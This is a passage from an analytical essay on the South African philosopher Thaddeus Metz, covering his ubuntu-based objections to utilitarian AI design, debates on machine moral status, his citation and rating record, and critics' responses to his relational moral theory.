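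Metz wrote "Confucianism and Ubuntu" (2011) with Daniel Bell, a political theorist who works on Confucianism. They compare the two traditions on three shared ideas: community is a central value, people should favour those close to them, and people tend to become morally better as they age. They also try to explain the differences between the traditions and suggest what each might learn from the other, without arguing that either is correct.

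His main joint work on law is a textbook, *Jurisprudence in an African Context*, with David Bilchitz and Oritsegbubemi Anthony Oyowe. The second edition (2024) has 445 pages and, according to its description on PhilPeople, is the only jurisprudence textbook to bring African ideas and texts into conversation with Western ones. The authors expanded the chapters on subjects such as natural law, critical race theory and punishment. They also included an excerpt on land reform from Metz's 2011 article on human rights.

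Oyowe had argued in 2013 that Metz could not have both community and human rights. Co-authorship may lead a critic to soften his criticism, but Oyowe published his objections years before the second edition. The textbook also presents several theories, so its authors don't have to agree on one.

### Why AI should not maximise utility

AI is a small part of Metz's work. His main contribution is the chapter "African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility" in Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021). He presented an early version in a 2019 debate with Tshilidzi Marwala, an engineer who was then vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg. Metz lists Marwala's work among the utilitarian approaches to AI.

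Metz treats machines as tools, so his question is how the people who make them ought to programme them. He thinks that the most common answer has been utilitarian, partly because well-being looks like something a computer could add up. He gives four reasons against it, drawn from values that he takes to be widespread in sub-Saharan Africa:

1. *Human dignity.* Each person has a worth that forbids using him or her merely as a means to the greater good. A self-driving car should not run over a pedestrian to get two injured passengers to hospital in time.
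2. *Group rights.* Peoples have rights, including the right to resist domination. If foreign powers enslaved a small African people to extract minerals, utilitarians might have to side with the enslavers, provided that enough people elsewhere benefited. An automated weapon should help the people who rebel.
3. *Family first.* A household robot should by default save the owner's mother before a visitor, even if the visitor is younger and healthier and would gain more from being saved.
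4. *Self-sacrifice.* A parent should be free to set a robot to save a sickly child first in a fire. A utilitarian would forbid this if saving the parent would produce slightly more well-being overall.

None of this depends on Metz's own moral theory. He reports that African thinkers usually base dignity on a vital force that comes from God or on membership in a community, and says that the argument works whichever account is right. The case for group rights is the least convincing of the four, because enslaving people violates the dignity of each of them, so the example would count against utilitarianism even if groups had no rights.

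The car is a better test. A utilitarian could first point out that a manufacturer would put the same software in thousands of cars, and the public would eventually learn that these cars would run people over to save their passengers. People would be afraid to walk near a road, and they might turn against self-driving cars altogether, which would lead to more deaths if the cars were safer than human drivers. These harms could easily outweigh the benefit of saving a few extra passengers.

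Metz discusses a similar reply in another case, where a sheriff can stop a mob from killing two innocent people by framing and executing one. He deals with it by supposing that nobody ever finds out, which is reasonable for one sheriff but much harder to suppose about a product sold to the public. Metz also criticizes only act-utilitarianism, which judges each act by its results, and not rule-utilitarianism, which judges acts by the results of general rules. But the act here is programming a whole fleet of cars, and its results are those of a general rule, so the distinction doesn't help him much.

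Even so, the utilitarian's answer depends on how the public would react. If people got used to such cars, the utilitarian's objection would weaken, but most of us think the pedestrian would still have a complaint. So the example is a good argument against the utilitarian's reasons, though a careful utilitarian would probably build much the same car as Metz would.

Metz claims only in a modest sense that these reasons are African. He defines African values as those long common among indigenous black peoples south of the Sahara and uncommon in many other places, and he expects readers elsewhere to share many of them. He takes the sheriff example from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, and credits Nozick and another American, Michael Slote, with first noticing the problem about self-sacrifice. The reasons based on group rights and on putting family first are more distinctive. Metz suggests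 that these two might also count against programming machines to follow Kantian principles, since Kantians already accept human dignity and the permissibility of self-sacrifice, but he left that argument for later work.

### Students, a manuscript and the moral status of machines

Metz's other involvement with AI is mostly professional. His longer CV shows that he supervised Samuel Segun's doctoral thesis at Johannesburg, "Constructing an Afro-ethical Framework for Autonomous Intelligent Systems", completed in 2021, with Catherine Botha as co-supervisor. At Pretoria he co-supervised Karabo Maiyane's thesis on dignity and AI, with Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem as main supervisor.

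In 2023 the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute hired Metz to vet a 140,000-word manuscript called "Life and Meaning in a Solved World". This is the subtitle of *Deep Utopia* (2024) by Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute, so the manuscript was almost certainly his. Bostrom asks what people would live for if technology had solved all their practical problems. In *Life, meaning of* (2020), his entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Metz had already named widespread automation by AI as one of the field's new directions. On his own theory, such a world would be rather worrying, since there would be no poverty or tyranny left for someone like Mandela to fight and perhaps little for someone like Einstein to discover. But people could still learn about the fundamental conditions of their lives and make art about them.

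Other philosophers have taken Metz's work further into AI than he has, using his account of moral status. On that account, a being has the highest status if it can be both a subject and an object of communal relationships. A subject can form such relationships itself, and an object is a being that ordinary humans could include in their "we", sympathise with, and harm or benefit. In *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, a reprint of a 2021 article, Wareham (2023) argues that a machine could in principle meet both conditions, even though Metz's standard looks biased towards humans.

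The main difficulty for Wareham is that a machine might only simulate caring. He replies that it is worse to deny status to a being that has it than to grant it to one that doesn't. He adds that a machine without real understanding could hardly keep up the simulation, because it would need to store more pieces of information than there are particles in the universe. This second reply is less convincing now, because the figure applies to a machine that looks up ready-made answers, and chatbots produce sympathetic conversation without storing them. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, describes chatbots as simulating human social life without sharing in it.

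Wareham argues that machines could be objects of communal relationships, pointing out that people already identify with robots in films and in their homes. But Metz's definition also requires that people be able to harm or benefit the machine, and a robot may have no welfare even if it makes audiences cry.

Xu's *An Afro-Communitarian Relational Theory of AI's Moral Status* (*American Philosophical Quarterly*, 2025) defends, in similar terms, the bolder claim that some AI can have moral status, in degrees that depend on its capacity for communion. Xu supports this by arguing that AI can engage in moral behaviour and be disposed to act morally. But on Metz's account, being a subject requires emotions as well as behaviour, such as feeling bad when another person's life goes badly.

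Metz himself doesn't seem to have entered this debate. The 2025 and 2026 publications at the top of his PhilPeople list cover subjects such as public healthcare, nudges and duties to oneself, and none has AI in its title. His 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions AI and superintelligence only in a list of topics to which other philosophers have applied ideas about meaning.

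## How critics, rating bodies and citation counts judge him

South Africa's National Research Foundation rates researchers after international reviewers assess their work. According to Leiter Reports, Metz got its highest rating in 2008, when he was the youngest professor and the only philosopher to do so. He reports an A1 rating, the top of the scale, for 2019 to 2024 and for 2025 to 2030. *A-rated Researchers* (Gear, 2025), a University of Pretoria list, confirms that he was one of six people at the university who held it in May 2025.

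The rating is good evidence that specialists respect his research as a whole, but weaker evidence about his African ethics. The reviewers can't have had much of that work to judge in 2008, since "Toward an African Moral Theory" was only a year old. Metz also reports that *Prospect*, a British magazine, named him one of the world's top 50 thinkers in 2020, which suggests he had become known outside philosophy, though not necessarily for ubuntu. In 2016 the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* used him in a clue. The correct response was "The Meaning of Life", the title of both his encyclopedia entry and a film co-written by John Cleese.

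### What the citation counts measure

Metz's CV lists more than 10,000 citations on Google Scholar and an h-index of 45, meaning 45 of his works have at least 45 citations each. Google Scholar counts almost any scholarly text it finds online, including theses and drafts. TopSciNet, a listing based on the more selective Scopus database, shows 2,677 citations up to 2025, or 2,312 excluding self-citations. The Scopus figures probably undercount him, because much of the discussion of ubuntu appears in edited books and African journals that Scopus doesn't cover.

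The two sources also rank him differently. Metz describes himself as the 47th most highly cited of 13,700 philosophers in Scopus, while TopSciNet puts him 61st of the same number, most likely because his figure includes self-citations and TopSciNet's doesn't. Either rank places him in the top half of one per cent. If his figure comes from the same kind of ranking, "most highly cited" isn't quite accurate, because TopSciNet ranks people by a composite score that also reflects measures such as the h-index and citations to single-authored papers.

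Self-citation doesn't explain his rise. In 2020 he ranked 131st of 7,775 philosophers, and about 19 per cent of the citations to his work were his own. By 2025 that share had fallen below 14 per cent, and citations by other people had nearly tripled.

Metz's citation counts could be just as high if most of the people citing him thought he was wrong. Molefe (2017), in *A critique of Thad Metz's African theory of moral status*, gives four reasons to doubt the theory, and the article adds as much to Metz's total as an endorsement would. The totals also include his work on meaning in life and other subjects, and there is only a little evidence of how they divide. Metz says that 11 of his articles are among the ten most cited ever in their journals, and he names the *Journal of Moral Education* and the *Journal of Chinese Philosophy*, which published his articles on ubuntu with Gaie and Bell.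 So people who write about African ethics evidently find his work hard to ignore.

### Doctoral students

Mpho Tshivhase, one of the 19 people who had completed doctorates under Metz by June 2026, graduated in April 2018 with a thesis on what it means for a person to be unique. The University of Johannesburg's *Meet the first African woman from South Africa to earn a PhD* (2018) announced the degree. Panyane notes in *Failure and humility* that Tshivhase went on to teach at Pretoria and became president of the Philosophical Society of Southern Africa. A headline in the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, had described the society's "demise" in a dispute over Africanising a Eurocentric outlook. Contributors to the same paper later argued about whether to celebrate Tshivhase's doctorate in racial terms.

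Doreen Sesiro, a lecturer at the University of Botswana, became the first African woman from that country with a doctorate in philosophy, according to the University of Pretoria's *#UPGraduation2023* (2023). She assessed biotechnological enhancement in the light of botho, or ubuntu, which is close to Metz's own work, while Tshivhase's topic is some distance from it. It speaks well of a supervisor that his students don't all write about his theory, but it also makes the doctorates better evidence of his influence on who does academic philosophy in southern Africa than on what they think.

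### The debate on *A Relational Moral Theory*

Journals have devoted four special issues to Metz's work since 2021, one on God and meaning and three on his moral theory, all of which include criticism of the 2022 book. The latest are a 2025 issue of *Social Theory and Practice* and a forthcoming issue of *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, whose articles are already online. A special issue is a better sign of standing than a high citation count, because each contributor has to work through the argument. Kirk Lougheed, who edited the 2025 issue, has also written a book with Metz, so the evidence is not completely independent, though the contributors still disagreed with Metz on many points.

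Woodard compares Metz's theory with one rival, Gyekye's ethics of the common good. By 2022 Metz was testing theories against sixteen judgements instead of twelve, and he claimed his own explained them all. He thought Gyekye's couldn't explain why it is wrong, at least to some degree, to get rich from selfish motives, fail to greet people, ignore customs, or stay single and childless.

Woodard suggests that Gyekye's theory could explain more of these if people pursued the common good together, through shared practices. Greeting elders, for example, may be part of a practice of mutual respect that improves everyone's lives. A person who greets an elder is taking part in that practice and needn't be trying to increase anybody's well-being, though well-being explains why the practice is worth keeping.

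Metz had objected that indirect theories of this kind leave out respect and that nobody in the African literature holds one. Woodard's example seems to answer the first objection fairly well. On the second, Woodard points out that when Gyekye asked Akan people what "good" meant, they listed patterns of behaviour as well as single deeds, though he says this is only a hint. But Metz can't easily press this objection, since he went looking for a new principle in 2007 because he couldn't find a well-defended one in the literature.

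Woodard also has three questions about Metz's theory itself:

1. Why should the ability to act make someone's interests count for more? Imagine that Agent is by nature capable of acting but never gets the chance, while Patient has no such capacity. Each would benefit equally from our help, and we can help only one. Metz's theory favours Agent, and Woodard can't see why.
2. Why is the *capacity* for communal relationships the highest good? People usually value a capacity because of what it produces when someone uses it well.
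3. Why does respecting the capacity give us reason to use it in some ways and not others? Two people could use it to form a relationship that makes everyone miserable. Kant rules out bad goals with a separate principle, the categorical imperative, and Metz needs something that does the same job.

Metz answered Woodard and the other contributors in the same issue, but his reply relevant to the first question came in 2025, in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*. There he says that moral status alone doesn't settle what people should do. For instance, it would be wrong to sacrifice an animal's urgent interests for a person's trivial ones. But the two benefits in Woodard's example are equal, so Agent still takes priority.

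The second question is the hardest. Metz can't say that the capacity gets its value from the relationships, because then a prisoner who will never have another relationship would have little dignity. He can say that his theory explains our judgements better if the capacity has this value in its own right. Anyone who accepts reflective equilibrium should count that as some support, but it won't be enough for someone who wants a reason to believe the claim apart from its usefulness to the theory.

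The third question matters for the theory's African content. A duty not to damage people's capacity for friendship explains why killing and torture are wrong, but most moral theories can explain that too. To explain why people should greet their neighbours, join in customs and marry, Metz needs a positive duty to exercise that capacity. If he can't derive that duty without appealing to the value of relationships themselves, he loses much of what sets his theory apart from its Western rivals.

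Metz could reply that a miserable relationship isn't really communal, since solidarity means improving other people's lives. That answers cases of malice and indifference, but it is less clear what he should say about a couple who sincerely try to help each other and fail for years.

### Metaphysics and psychology

Metz prefers not to rest morality on claims about what exists, such as the existence of ancestors or a vital force. In *How not to ground an African moral theory*, Flikschuh (2025) argues that Metz does so anyway when he bases people's moral status on one of their properties. If so, Metz may be rejecting only African metaphysics, and Flikschuh asks whether philosophers should be as open to African accounts of reality as they are to Western ones.

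Metz has a partial defence. Nearly everyone agrees that human beings can make friends, while far fewer agree that there is a vital force, so his starting point is less controversial. But this advantage holds only among readers who don't already believe in a vital force. Those who do can just as naturally base dignity on it, and the step from "people have this property" to "people matter" is the same in both cases.

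In *Relational Moral Philosophy Needs Relational Moral Psychology*, Calcott and Earp call the book a must-read but would like it to use more evidence about how people think. They cite the psychologist Margaret Clark and her colleagues, who distinguish two kinds of relationship. In communal relationships, such as friendships, people give according to need. In exchange relationships, such as those between customers and tradesmen, they expect a comparable benefit in return.

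In a 1979 study, Clark and Judson Mills found that repaying a favour made a person more attractive to someone who wanted an exchange relationship, and less attractive to someone who wanted a communal one. Calcott and Earp conclude that friendliness can be unwelcome in the wrong setting. Few people want romantic advice or an expensive present from their plumber. Metz holds that people should also be friendly to those they trade with, and he needs to say what this requires. He could fairly easily reply that a good plumber shows solidarity by fixing the pipes honestly. But then his theory might give him a weaker case against competitive markets than he hoped.

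Calcott and Earp also point out that his account gives newborn babies only partial moral status. It could give the same partial status to a highly intelligent alien that cared deeply for its own kind but couldn't commune with us. These are serious problems for a theory that Metz defends mainly by arguing that it fits common judgements.

In his 2025 reply, Metz considers another of Calcott and Earp's suggestions, that drugs such as MDMA, used safely under supervision, might help people become closer. He says he would not want a spouse who was with him because of drugs, since he wants to be freely chosen, and he asks readers whether they feel the same. Many will, but Calcott and Earp had in mind people engaging more deeply in one another's lives, which could include a couple who have already chosen each other. Metz also relies here on readers' own reactions, the method Calcott and Earp wanted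 him to supplement.

Metz does address evidence when a critic cites it. The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf cited studies of cooperation between humans and animals such as wolves and orcas. Metz doubted that the studies showed the kind of cooperation his theory requires, but allowed that chimpanzees might be an exception.

In the same reply, Metz responds to Qingjuan Sun, who writes on Confucian ethics and worried that his theory denies people a right to be alone. He concedes that it implies a rough duty to come closer to others, but answers that other people may have no right to enforce this duty, so a hermit might have "a right to do wrong". The same reasoning may help with Oyowe's example of the gay man in a hostile community. His neighbours would act wrongly if they shunned him, but nobody would have the right to force them to be his friends.

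### Is the theory African?

Mogobe Ramose had his own account of ubuntu well before Metz did. He taught Western philosophy in Europe while in political exile and published *African Philosophy through Ubuntu* in 1999. The University of Hildesheim's *Ubuntu beyond the canon* (2026), an interview with him, traces his concern with justice between languages to his schooldays, when he excelled in Latin while his mother tongue had no academic recognition.

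In the 2007 symposium, Ramose compared Metz to Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal theorist who held that every legal system rests on one basic norm. Ramose thought African ethics did not need such a norm. Wiredu and the Congolese theologian Bénézet Bujo had both analysed African ethics systematically and critically without looking for one, which Ramose took as an implicit rejection of the search. He also rejected Metz's distinction between describing a people's morality and constructing a moral theory.

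Metz replies that his project is constructive, not descriptive. This answers the charge that he misdescribes a way of life, but it doesn't answer Ramose, who thinks the form of African ethical thought is part of its content. If African thinkers have reasons for doing without a single principle, someone who takes their judgements and adds one leaves those reasons out.

Ramose's evidence is weaker than his argument, though, because Wiredu's own first principle, sympathetic impartiality, sounds a good deal like a basic norm. At least one major African philosopher was apparently willing to look for such a norm, as Metz was, even if he found a different one.

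In *Humanness and Harmony*, Allais (2022) accepts that Metz has given ubuntu clear content and made it plausible that it is an important value. She denies that ubuntu can explain what makes every act right or wrong, or that a theory claiming this is African in any significant sense. She also doubts that ubuntu can support human rights. She responded to Metz's book again in *Relations, communing, and intuitions* (2025).

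Her first doubt is somewhat persuasive. Metz can explain why torture is wrong by saying that it is extremely unfriendly, but it is unfriendly partly because it hurts. His single value already includes well-being, cooperation and a sense of belonging, so it may actually be several values.

Whether her second doubt holds depends largely on what "African" means. Metz uses the word for ideas that have long been salient in the region, even if some Africans reject them and some people elsewhere share them. By that standard, the ideas his theory draws on are African, and a single-principle theory built from them can be called African in a modest sense. But if Ramose is right that African ethics has mostly done without a single principle, the same standard counts against calling that feature of the theory African.

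Edwin Etieyibo, who works on African philosophy, went further in the *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* issue and called Metz's approach "cultural imperialism". He objected that Metz takes what he likes from African thought and drops what an international audience of philosophers would find unpromising. Metz answers that no people has worked out everything about right and wrong. For example, some African philosophers have apparently approved of giving men and women different education and jobs, and he sees no reason to build that into a theory. He adds that he has also urged the West to become less Western.

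Metz is surely right about sexism. He is less convincing when he says that Etieyibo could defend his position only by adopting relativism, the view that no philosophical claim is true for everyone. Etieyibo could believe in universal moral truths and still object to who decides which African ideas survive. Most of the philosophers in Metz's international audience probably have Western training. They are good judges of whether an argument is valid, but they may reject an idea because it is unfamiliar, without always realizing it.

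### Who may build it

Metz had already faced personal criticism when he and Ward Jones, a philosopher at Rhodes University, discussed the problem in *The politics of philosophy in Africa* (2015). They wrote about the political and personal attacks that philosophers in South Africa, both white and black, sometimes face when they write about the continent. They tried to state the critics' case at its strongest and to examine it in what they call "the cooler realm of philosophical discussion".

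A strong version of this criticism can grant that Metz acts in good faith and that his theory is sound. He trained at Cornell and writes in the style that leading English-language journals prefer. Readers with the same training will find his account of ubuntu easier to use than Ramose's, so they will cite it, and newcomers will take it for the African view. African philosophers who think about ethics differently must then spend their time answering him, and every answer raises his citation count. Over time, the people whose traditions supplied the material lose much of their say in how everyone else understands it, which would be unfair to them.

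This seems to me the kind of criticism that better arguments for the theory can't remove.

It is harder to say what Metz should have done instead. Jones argues in *Philosophers, Their Context, and Their Responsibilities* that philosophers owe something to the places where they work, including an effort to increase understanding. If so, a lecturer in Johannesburg who taught only Kant and Mill would have failed his students in another way. Metz has also trained African philosophers and written books with two of his critics, Oyowe and Molefe, so others share some of the credit, though this doesn't change which style the journals prefer. A critic could add that people with Metz's training have the advantage in the "cooler realm" too.

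Metz has used his theory to propose reforms to the global economy. Peter Mwipikeni objects that reforms are misguided within a "racialised world order" that people must first tear down. Lougheed and Metz (2025), in *Advancing global economic justice in the face of race*, reply that Mwipikeni's more radical proposals are much more vulnerable to his own criticism. They add that Metz's ethic would forbid a racist system and would require compensation for its victims if one arose. This shows that the theory does not tolerate racism, but Mwipikeni could accept all of it and still doubt that the people who benefit from the present system would ever agree to pay compensation.
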